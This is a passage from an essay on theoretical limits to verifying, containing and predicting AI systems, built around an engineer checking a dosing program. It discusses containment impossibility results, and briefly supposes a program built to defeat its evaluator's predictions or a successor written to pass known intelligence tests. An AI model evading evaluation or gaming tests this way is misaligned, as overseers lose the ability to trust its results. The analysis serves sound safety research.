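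Using a Turing-complete language doesn't by itself prevent people from proving how a program behaves. They can prove, for example, that a loop that counts down to zero halts. Complicated inputs don't rule out a proof either, since the cap on B's dose holds for every possible sensor reading.

A more serious obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of the harms to exclude. In the proof, harm occurs when a named routine runs, but a real plant has no such routine. A dose that is harmless on Monday could be dangerous on Tuesday because a filter has failed. This is a severe problem for anyone who wants to prove safety, but it is unrelated to undecidability.

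Whether someone could build a system out of verifiable parts that can also help with epidemics is an engineering question, and the halting problem doesn't answer it. Alfonseca and colleagues may well be right that the methods available in 2021 were nowhere near sufficient. They also admit that we run billions of programs with no formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that our phones won't start a nuclear war. They reasonably doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but the theorem applies equally to programs for phones and for superintelligences, so it can't distinguish them.

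### Building only machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue from the same theorem that if nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, developers should build systems whose architecture guarantees alignment. Melo and colleagues define alignment using a judge, a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input.

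An ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of simple operations on an input of fixed length, so it always halts. If the input is L bits long, someone could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and give every output to the judge. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, though Melo and colleagues say that the method is intractable. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, has roughly 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

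The title of their paper overstates the role of halting. As the program U showed, no algorithm can decide whether a program ever returns 7, even if it is given only programs that always halt. Exhaustive checking works for the neural network because the network has finitely many inputs and is also guaranteed to halt. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) likewise connects the possibility of exact evaluation to fixed-length inputs.

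*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier preprint by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), explains how easily a system can lose the guarantee that it will stop. A language model stops because its developers limit how much text it may produce at once. If someone puts the model in a loop and lets it act repeatedly, as AI agents do, the whole system may run forever even though each step finishes. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. The number of cases then grows quickly, since k steps with L bits of input each give 2^(kL) possible sequences, and the judge has to assess a whole sequence of actions instead of a single output.

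They agree that the finite memory of real computers makes verification decidable only in theory, and suggest that designers aim for a limit more like 2^80 steps, which they call tractable. Even 2^80 steps would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 38 million years, and would take a million such computers about 38 years.

Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, which is to run the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The line that caps B's dose is such a filter. The filter works whatever the network does, so nobody has to check 2^L inputs. But it needs an acceptable substitute for every input, and in some emergencies every available dose may be harmful. It also needs a judge, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining one is the main difficulty. Halting alone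 guarantees very little, because a program can return a lethal dose and then halt.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and boards of every size

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not avoid the problem. His first argument uses a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

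The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects together with the relations that hold between them. In a chessboard with its pieces, for example, the objects are the squares and the pieces, and the relations include "is next to" and "stands on". We can describe such structures in first-order logic, a formal language with words for "every", "some", "and" and "not". To check whether the sentence "every pawn has an empty square in front of it" is true of a particular 8 by 8 board, we can look at each pawn. Any first-order sentence about any one finite structure is decidable in this way, by going through the objects.

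Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof uses a board to record a computation, with the first row showing the machine's tape at the start, the second row showing it one step later, and so on. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence which states that the first row is the starting tape, that each row follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the machine halts in some row. Some finite board fits this description if and only if the machine halts. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever, so an algorithm that could decide whether it is true in all of them would solve the halting problem.

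Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether a single fixed finite structure is safe. He says this is not enough for a general AI, because the guarantee must cover whichever configuration the system turns itself into next.

A developer with one machine on known hardware doesn't seem to need a guarantee over all finite structures. The plant has one controller with a known amount of memory, and she wants to know what B will do on it. If the plant might buy more memory, she can set a maximum. There are finitely many structures up to any given size (apart from relabelling the objects), so the question is still decidable in principle. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if she sets no limit on growth. Gumbau Mezquita's separate theorem about whether safety survives self-modification also concerns a general algorithm, and the developer can instead ask for a new certificate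 each time A proposes a successor.

Someone who does want a guarantee for every size may still be able to get one, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for all sentences, and a particular sentence may still have a proof. For instance, on a board of any size, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because each diagonal step changes its row by one and its column by one, which keeps it on the same colour. Similarly, B's cap holds however much memory the controller has.

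### Decidable but infeasible

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite structure can take too long. His example is again chess on the ordinary 8 by 8 board. The game is finite, so in principle anyone can solve it by backward induction, which starts with the final positions, where the result is known, and works back one move at a time to the opening. He puts the number of positions at about 10^44. A computer that processed a billion billion positions per second would need about 3 × 10^18 years, a couple of hundred million times the age of the universe.

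Gumbau Mezquita connects this to complexity theory by arguing that verifying a self-improving AI on a fixed structure is PSPACE-hard. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves a PSPACE-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, but nobody has proved it.

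The chess example doesn't quite illustrate this. Hardness describes how the work grows as the input grows, so it can apply to chess on N by N boards but not to a single board of 64 squares. Ordinary chess is infeasible to solve by backward induction because 10^44 positions are too many to work through. He also states that generalised chess is PSPACE-complete, which is true only if the rules limit the length of games. Without a limit, it is harder. Finally, he claims that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential time. That assumption rules out polynomial time, but not the running times between polynomial and exponential.

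For the hardness result, Gumbau Mezquita also assumes without proof that describing safe behaviour for a self-improving system requires a very expressive logic, one that can capture every PSPACE property of ordered finite structures. Some safety properties may need such a logic, but the cap on the dose doesn't. PSPACE-hardness also describes only the worst case, and he says that it doesn't make every specification intractable. For example, nobody can search all 10^44 chess positions, but we know that a light-squared bishop is always on a light square.

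He derives a trilemma from these results. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, complete if it certifies every safe one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. No verifier can be all three for every system and specification, assuming that P and PSPACE differ. A verifier that must cover all finite structures and always give an answer cannot be both sound and complete, however long it takes.

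Developers can choose which of the three to give up. Exhaustive search gives up tractability. Testing gives up soundness, and Gumbau Mezquita thinks current industry practice most resembles a cycle of certifying a system statistically, letting it change and certifying it again. Proof-carrying code, where a program must come with a proof that the recipient can check quickly, gives up completeness. As he says, a system under this rule can't take a safe action if the proof would be too long. How serious this limitation is depends on how many useful programs have short proofs, which we can't work out from the trilemma. For a narrow enough class of programs, developers may not have to give up any of the three. If every candidate must end with the line that caps the dose, the engineer can check that one property soundly, completely and in a few seconds.

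### Impossible, infeasible and unproved

These arguments support different conclusions, and people often move from one to another. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider treats the harm theorem as showing that perfect containment of any superintelligent AI is impossible, and recommends spending resources on risk management instead. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. Risk management may be a good idea anyway, but a result about the class of all programs doesn't establish that proof is impossible for every powerful program in the class.

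Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be with an example that also helps distinguish the conclusions. Among all Turing machines with n states and two symbols that start on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks before it halts. No algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it is a busy beaver. In the journal version, they add that the problem can be decided for any given n, but that the algorithms must become more complex without limit as n grows.

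When they wrote, nobody had settled the case of five states. The longest-running machine known to halt did so after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, though nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the remaining machines do run forever, which confirmed the record, and checked the proof in Coq. These machines' behaviour was proved after decades without a proof, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

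Alfonseca and colleagues report a six-state machine that halts after more than 10^36534 steps. No computer could ever run it to the end, but people know that it halts because they worked out mathematically what it would do.

If the engineer has no proof about B, she can't infer from the theorem about all programs whether another week of work would produce one. She can't infer this from a worst-case bound either, unless B is one of the bad cases.

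## What the theory of prediction rules out

The halting problem limits what anyone can work out from a program's text. People more often predict a system from its past behaviour, but this is limited too. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that for every prediction method a computer can carry out, a computer can also produce a pattern that the method never learns. His argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the system producing the pattern is.

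### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Suppose a system outputs an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor guesses each bit from the ones before it. One simple predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. We can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by working out each guess and writing down the opposite. Before the first bit there is a tie, so the guess is 0 and we write 1. Now 1 is more common, so the guess is 1 and we write 0. That makes another tie, so the same two steps repeat, and the sequence goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

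That sequence is easy to continue. A predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit could do it. But the same construction defeats this second predictor with 1, 1, 1, 1, which the majority predictor gets right from the second bit onwards. Combining the two doesn't help either. For example, a predictor could follow whichever of them has made fewer mistakes, and use the majority predictor when they are tied. The construction defeats this one with a sequence that begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.

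The construction works on any predictor P, as long as P is a program that always returns a guess.

```
bits = empty list
repeat forever:
    guess = P(bits)
    output 1 - guess and add it to bits
```

This program is only a few lines longer than P. If P is very sophisticated, then so is the program's copy of it, but the program adds only a reversal of P's guess. The same method works if P gives probabilities instead of guesses. The program can output whichever bit P gives the lower probability, so P never gives the actual bit a probability above 50%.

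Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg's paper *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* sets out the two conditions Putnam thought such a formula should meet. A computer should be able to calculate it, and it should eventually pick up any pattern that a computer could generate. Diagonal arguments like the one above show that no formula meets both conditions. Carnap replied that some of these patterns weren't worth considering, such as one that depends on which positions in the sequence are prime numbers, because no physicist would take such a law seriously. That reply may be fair for nature, but it is weaker for software, since any programmer can write a program that behaves differently at prime numbers.

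One way out is to allow predictions that no computer can calculate. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, considered a predictor that averages the forecasts of all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those that have done well. A forecast's score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came up, so lower scores are better. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that the predictor's total score exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's starting weight. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, that amount is 10, however long the sequence.

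But no computer can run it, because no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses. A computer can produce better and better approximations of a variant, but it can't calculate how far off they are. Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for when to stop and use the current approximation produces an ordinary computable predictor, which will fail on some sequence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) finds a similar conflict for probabilities of arithmetical statements, which remain uncomputable even under the weaker assumptions it considers.

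Although every predictor fails on some sequence, no computable sequence defeats every predictor, because anyone who has the program that generates the sequence can predict every bit by running it. The engineer at the water plant is trying to predict one program, B, and B could defeat her method at every step only if it could compute what her method would predict.

### Someone who wants to be unpredictable

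Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that a person could falsify any prediction of her choice. He imagines someone with this as her main aim. She has at least two options, knows all the information the predictor is using, and can work out its consequences before she has to choose. If the information implied that she would take a particular option, she would work this out and take a different one. So the information implies either a false prediction or no prediction. Scriven notes that it would be simple to program a computer with the same aim.

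Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the subject can work it out without being told. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He accepts, however, that a predictor with data or a skill unknown to the subject can succeed for as long as it stays unknown. He adds that acting on such predictions tends to give them away, so someone with a secret advantage should save it for when a lot is at stake.

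Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), point out that Scriven tacitly assumes the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both do enough calculation to finish, even though the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

Suppose the avoider is a program that must choose within 1,000 steps. A predictor with 2,000 steps can simulate it up to its deadline and see what it chooses. The avoider doesn't have enough steps to copy this calculation. An avoider with 5,000 steps could copy it and do the opposite, but a predictor with 10,000 steps could then predict that avoider. If both had perfect information and both finished, the prediction would be right, because the predictor makes no mistakes, and also wrong, because the avoider does the opposite. So they can't both finish. Scriven's argument also fails without time limits, because the predictor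 and the avoider would each wait forever for the other.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for any possible predictor there is some possible avoider it can't predict, but they deny that Scriven's stronger conclusion follows, that some possible avoider defeats every possible predictor. I think they are right, and the same distinction applies to Putnam's argument. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, observe that a diagonal argument leads to a contradiction only when a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, which here means reversing its own predictions. Such an argument doesn't show that a more powerful type of machine can't predict a weaker one.

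The engineer has an advantage over B because she has until morning, while B has to return a dose every minute. Even if B contained her whole method and were written to defeat it, B would have to finish running the method within its minute. She would lose this advantage if B had much faster hardware than she did, or if her method stopped early and B could copy the shortened version.

An avoider can also falsify less exact predictions. Scriven points out that if someone predicts it will choose an even-numbered option 70% of the time, it can do so 30% of the time instead. But it cannot falsify the prediction that it will choose one of the options it has. He concludes that, for psychology, knowing the range of alternatives open to a person is more important than knowing exact laws. The cap on B's dose restricts B's alternatives, however determined B is to surprise the engineer.

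### How complex a general predictor must be

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that a simple predictor can't even learn all reasonably simple sequences.

He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, and a predictor's complexity in the same way. A predictor learns a sequence if, after finitely many mistakes, it is right about every bit. This standard is generous because nobody has to know when the last mistake has happened. He also gives predictors unlimited time and memory.

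Some very simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if a million random bits come first. But by Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity greater than n, give or take a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor.

The proof takes only a few steps:

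1. Let p be a predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity n or less.
2. By the diagonal construction, some sequence defeats p at every bit, and its complexity is at most that of p plus a constant.
3. Since p doesn't learn this sequence, its complexity must be greater than n.
4. So the complexity of p plus the constant is greater than n.

Predictors of about that size do exist. Legg describes one that needs only about n bits plus a small multiple of the logarithm of n. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that output endless sequences. At each step, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then predicts the next bit of one whose output matches the bits so far. Eventually it follows the right program. However, h is hard to find, because no algorithm can compute it for every n.

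Legg also shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. The predictor tries all programs of up to n bits, running each for 2^(n+1) steps. The hard sequences, which demand a complex predictor, are therefore practically impossible to compute, and no machine that anyone builds will compute many bits of one. But the short predictor is no practical help in predicting real machines, because at the hundredth bit it already needs about 6 × 10^60 steps.

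The theorem rules out a small universal method that would work on every sequence, including those that would take too long for anyone to produce. It therefore doesn't explain why real AI systems are hard to predict. People can't predict ordinary machines by brute force because it would take too much computation.

### Good predictors that nobody can prove to be good

Legg's other main theorem is about whether we could recognise a powerful predictor. For any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "p learns every computable sequence of complexity up to n", there is a number m such that the system cannot prove any true statement of this form with n greater than m.

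To see why, suppose we write a program that goes through all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor can do this for n = 1,000,000, and then prints that predictor. The search program needs a description of the formal system, some code for checking proofs, and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write. It might be a few thousand bits long. But it would then be a short description of a predictor that, by the earlier theorem, has no description much shorter than a million bits. So the search never finds such a proof. (The argument assumes that whatever the system proves about predictors is true, which is slightly more than consistency.)

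Legg estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text) for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. For a larger n, we could write a version of his predictor for every possible value of h, and at least one of them would work, but we couldn't prove within the system which one.

The theorem about size concerns prediction, because it sets how complex a program must be to predict what a whole class of systems will do. The theorem about proof concerns recognition, because it limits our ability to prove that a predictor is powerful, even though powerful predictors exist. If being good at prediction is a large part of being intelligent, as some researchers who have proposed measures of intelligence believe, then beyond a certain level we can't prove that a system is intelligent in this sense, even when it is. Legg draws a similar conclusion about agents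 that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. He thinks the development of very general predictors will have to become mainly experimental.

That conclusion seems too strong for practical systems, because the predictors in the theorem are too slow to use. A short program can generate a single sequence that no fast predictor can learn. It works through a list of all programs, returning to each one infinitely often. At step t it runs the program whose turn it is on the bits so far, for up to 2^t steps, and outputs the opposite of that program's guess. Any predictor that always answers within 2^t steps will be wrong about this sequence infinitely often. So once n is large enough to cover this short program, no predictor that fast can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The theorem still allows a proof that a usable predictor does well on a narrower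 class of sequences, or that one usable predictor does better on that class than another.

### Systems with no shortcut

Even if we know a system's program and have a computer to run it on, predicting its behaviour may be slow. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps much faster than running every step. He suggested that such systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model.

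Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which he numbered from 0 to 255.

We can predict some of Rule 128's behaviour without running it. A cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a solid stretch of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step, and a stretch of 1,000 will be gone after 500 steps. Rule 110, by contrast, is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

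Irreducibility limits how little computation a prediction can take, but someone with a copy of the system and a faster computer can still get the answer first. The definition is somewhat loose. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. It is also hard to show that a system has no shortcut, and Wolfram's claim that most complex-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments.

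### Predicting at a coarser scale

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an irreducible automaton might become predictable if we ignored some of the detail. Physicists do this routinely. They can easily forecast the temperature of an office, though nobody can follow the 10^25 or so air molecules in it.

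They divide the row into blocks of N cells, replace each block with a single value, and look for a new rule that works on these values alone. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising the blocks must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if we divide its row into blocks of three cells and write 1 for a solid block (three 1s) and 0 for any other, the resulting row follows rule 128. Suppose the starting row has exactly 1,000 solid blocks, all adjacent. We can say at once that no solid blocks will be left after 1,500 steps, though we can't say what the individual cells will be.

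They found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30, and didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. In their later paper they argue that the chance of finding a summary approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

The evidence for predictable summaries of irreducible systems is thin. Nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and the only predictable summary they report for it is trivial. They divide the row into blocks of five and write 1 for the block 01010 and 0 for everything else. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so after one step every value in the summary is 0 and stays 0. A review chapter, *Prediction* (2010), overstates this result when it describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple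 and predictable". Israeli and Goldenfeld do give a non-trivial case, but they built it for the purpose by running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side and ignoring rule 110.

The trivial case is the more interesting one for verification. Five neighbouring cells depend only on seven cells in the row before, which have 128 possible combinations. Someone can check all 128 and find that none of them leads to 01010. This proves that this system, which can carry out any computation, will never produce that pattern, from any starting row, however long it runs. The engineer has the same sort of knowledge about the cap on B's dose.

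Useful summaries can be hard to find. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for cases where one of the 256 rules summarises another. They calculate that the original brute-force search would have taken about 10^27 years for blocks of seven cells, at a thousand steps a second. Their faster search handled blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop and found 56 new cases, all with blocks of five or six. They saw no pattern in which summaries work, and they leave open how to prove that none are missing. A search like this also finds whatever summary happens to exist, and an exact forecast of something else doesn't help someone who needs to know about the chlorine level.

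### Which predictions remain possible

Once the engineer has the noon readings, she can still run a copy of B to find its noon dose. If B is irreducible, she can't get the answer much faster than B does, but B takes less than a minute.

She can also estimate how often B will return a high dose by running it on thousands of past readings. The diagonal argument shows that every method of extrapolating from such a record is unreliable for some programs. But it gives her no reason to think her method fails for B, unless B can work out what she expects and has been built, or has learned, to do something else. In that case a good record would be weak evidence, and she would do better to keep her test data where B can't access it.

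The safest thing to predict is a property shared by every output B could return, because it holds whether or not B knows about the prediction and however much computing power B has. This matters more if A keeps producing successors. If each one runs faster than the last and her own computers stay the same, she will eventually be unable to simulate a successor before it acts. But she can still reject any successor that doesn't end with the cap.

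## The argument that general intelligence cannot be recognised

The engineer may accept having no forecast of B's doses and still want to know whether B has become generally intelligent. In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues write that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because displaying superintelligence is one of the properties that Rice's theorem covers.

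The paper doesn't spell out the proof, but it works the same way as the earlier one about doubling. Let W be a program that runs an arbitrary program P on an input w and then answers every question as a superintelligent program would. W is superintelligent exactly when P halts on w, so a program that could decide whether any given program is superintelligent would solve the halting problem.

The proof assumes that a superintelligent program is possible. This is harmless, because if no program could be superintelligent, a checker that always answered "no" would be right. A more doubtful assumption is that whether a program is superintelligent depends only on which answers it gives.

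As with harm, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it does not rule out judging a particular one. It also concerns judging a program from its text, whereas a machine that has "arrived" is presumably running. If W has run for a year in silence, there may be no way to tell whether it will ever say anything intelligent. Once it starts answering, people can look at the answers. They might still fail to see how good the answers are, but the theorem does not imply that they will.

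### Judging a program more intelligent than the judge

Yampolskiy thinks recognising an improvement would be hard even without Rice's theorem. A rewrite usually makes a program better at some things and worse at others. He writes that "no change is strictly an improvement", which is too strong, since a program that gives the same answers in half the time has improved and lost nothing. But if B replaces most of A's code, the change will probably bring losses as well as gains, and someone has to decide how much each matters.

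He also thinks that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. The science of testing for intelligence beyond that of the most gifted people, whose IQ he puts at about 200, is in its infancy. The problem recurs at every step of recursive self-improvement, because A has to judge B, B has to judge its own successor, and each judge is supposed to be less capable than the program it judges.

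The judging may also go wrong. Yampolskiy reports AI researcher Hugo de Garis's concern that a system's top-level structures judge changes elsewhere in the system, but nothing above them judges changes to them. Yampolskiy adds that bugs which do no visible damage are hard to detect and may build up over generations until the system misjudges its successors. He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who raises the possibility that none of the qualities we want to increase correlates with the ability to design better software. In that case, B could beat A on every intelligence test and still be no better at writing programs.

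This makes a stronger case than the theorem does, because it concerns the position A and the engineer are actually in. But a less intelligent examiner can still set problems that are hard to solve and easy to mark. For example, the engineer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers on a laptop, give B the product and ask for the factors. If B finds them in a minute, it has done something she can't do, and she can check the answer with a single multiplication. She can also compare two chess programs that are both far better than she is by having them play each other, since she only needs to know the rules to see which won.

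Neither method helps if she asks B which of two plans for the town's water supply will work better over the next twenty years. To mark the answer now, she would need judgement about as good as B's. Some tests also have a ceiling. Yampolskiy mentions that checkers has been solved, so once a program plays it perfectly, its results can't show any further gain in intelligence.

### A single scale for all tasks

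If a program improves at chess but gets worse at poker, we need to know how much each game counts to say whether it is more intelligent overall. Shane Legg, who has also proved limits on what predictors can learn, and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer that covers every task. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

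In each round, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

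An agent π then has the universal intelligence

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that never pays out more than 1 in total. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight.

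Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, and intelligence tests count that as correct. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Agents score higher under these weights if they expect the world to be simple in this way.

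The measure ranks some simple agents plausibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does extremely well in one rather complex environment and badly in nearly all others. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one.

The measure also gives a definite but odd answer about chess and poker. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 2,000 bits and the shortest description of poker takes 1,990. Poker then counts 1,024 times as much, so gaining a thousandth of the available reward at poker would make up for losing all of it at chess. The 10-bit difference may not mean much, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expect this to matter little for highly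 intelligent machines if the language is simple, but had found no elegant way to remove the problem.

Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. Without some set of weights, though, we can call B more intelligent than A only if B does at least as well in every environment.

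### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can calculate K for every environment. If we find a 500-bit program that describes an environment, we know K is at most 500. To show it is exactly 500, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and may never halt.

The measure also sums over infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it. As with Solomonoff's predictor, nobody can calculate in general how far off the approximation still is.

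We can still compare particular agents without calculating their scores. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent which remembers its last two actions will generally do better than one which remembers none, because it can exploit every pattern the other can and more. They add that such comparisons are usually difficult for more complex agents, and a self-improving AI would certainly be complex.

They present the formula as a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of a random sequence. A sequence is random if it has no regularities, which nobody can check, so in practice people look for a long list of known regularities. If we defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all and still followed a simple pattern. Similarly, if the engineer accepts any successor that passes a fixed set of intelligence tests, and A knows the tests,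 A may write a program that is good at those tests and little else.

### What a computable test gives up

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test that someone could run on a person, an animal or a machine of any speed. They started from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and changed the parts that make it impractical.

The first change is to the measure of complexity. A common substitute for K, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 110, and a 90-bit program that takes 2^30 steps scores 120. Levin's measure is the lowest score of any program that produces the required output. Once we have found one that scores 110, we can ignore every program longer than 110 bits and stop any program that runs for more than 2^110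 steps. The search is then finite, though in this case hopelessly long. However, a problem with a short description now counts as complex if the description takes a long time to run.

The second change is to use a finite sample of environments, so the result is an estimate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe sample only environments that separate good agents from bad ones, react immediately and are balanced in the score that agents can expect. The test adapts its difficulty to the agent. The examiner can stop it at any time and get a score, which is more reliable the longer the test has run. Some versions also account for the agent's speed.

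An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo asked people to continue sequences of letters, graded in difficulty by Levin's measure. An easy sequence was a, d, g, j, which continues with m. A harder one was a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g because it alternates between the sequences a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers then showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the sequence test captured at most part of intelligence.

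A good score on letter sequences is evidence of general intelligence in a person, because people who can do these puzzles can usually do many other things, but this need not be true of a program. A computable test therefore can't assure us that an agent that does well on the sampled tasks will also do well on others. If a successor has replaced most of its predecessor's code, the predecessor's record doesn't help much either.

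### Fox's objection

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to apply Rice's theorem to intelligence. He calls any set of Turing machines a trait and counts every trait that isn't semantic as syntactic. A limit on running time is therefore syntactic in his terms, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover it.

His argument that intelligence is syntactic goes as follows:

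1. An intelligent program has to be reasonably fast. More exactly, there is some computable function t such that every intelligent program answers every input of length n within t(n) steps.
2. For any program, we can write another that gives the same answers more slowly, by adding pointless loops.
3. With enough pointless loops, the second program takes longer than t(n). By step 1 it isn't intelligent, although its answers are the same as those of an intelligent program.
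4. So intelligence doesn't depend only on inputs and outputs, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Fox proves that the conclusion follows from step 1, but step 1 is a conjecture. He asks us to imagine ChatGPT taking a year to reply to every question. The replies might be impressive, but he thinks we would be less inclined to call the system intelligent. He is more confident that superintelligence requires speed, because a superintelligent machine must outperform people at everything, including bullet chess, where each player has only a minute or two for the whole game.

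Legg and Hutter take the opposite view. They consider adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. That seems right, but it only shows that using fewer resources doesn't make a system more intelligent, and Fox requires only a minimum speed. In their formula, the environment also waits for the agent to move, however long that takes. The water plant doesn't wait, so if B finds the perfect dose an hour late, the plant has gone an hour without it.

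Step 1 is also less demanding than it sounds, because the time limit t can be any function that a computer can calculate, including one that allows a billion years per question. An intelligent program could meet the limit even on a question it can't solve, by answering "I don't know" when its time was up. A short question can be very hard, and failing to solve it doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Mathematicians, for example, have worked on Goldbach's conjecture since 1742 without settling it.

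Fox makes a similar argument about containment. One program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then return the same harmless answer as another program that never touched the secret. Anyone watching the first program's memory could read the secret, so on his definition only the second program is contained. This may be a good reason to think that containment is syntactic, but it doesn't affect the theorem about harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved directly, with HaltHarm, without needing Rice's theorem.

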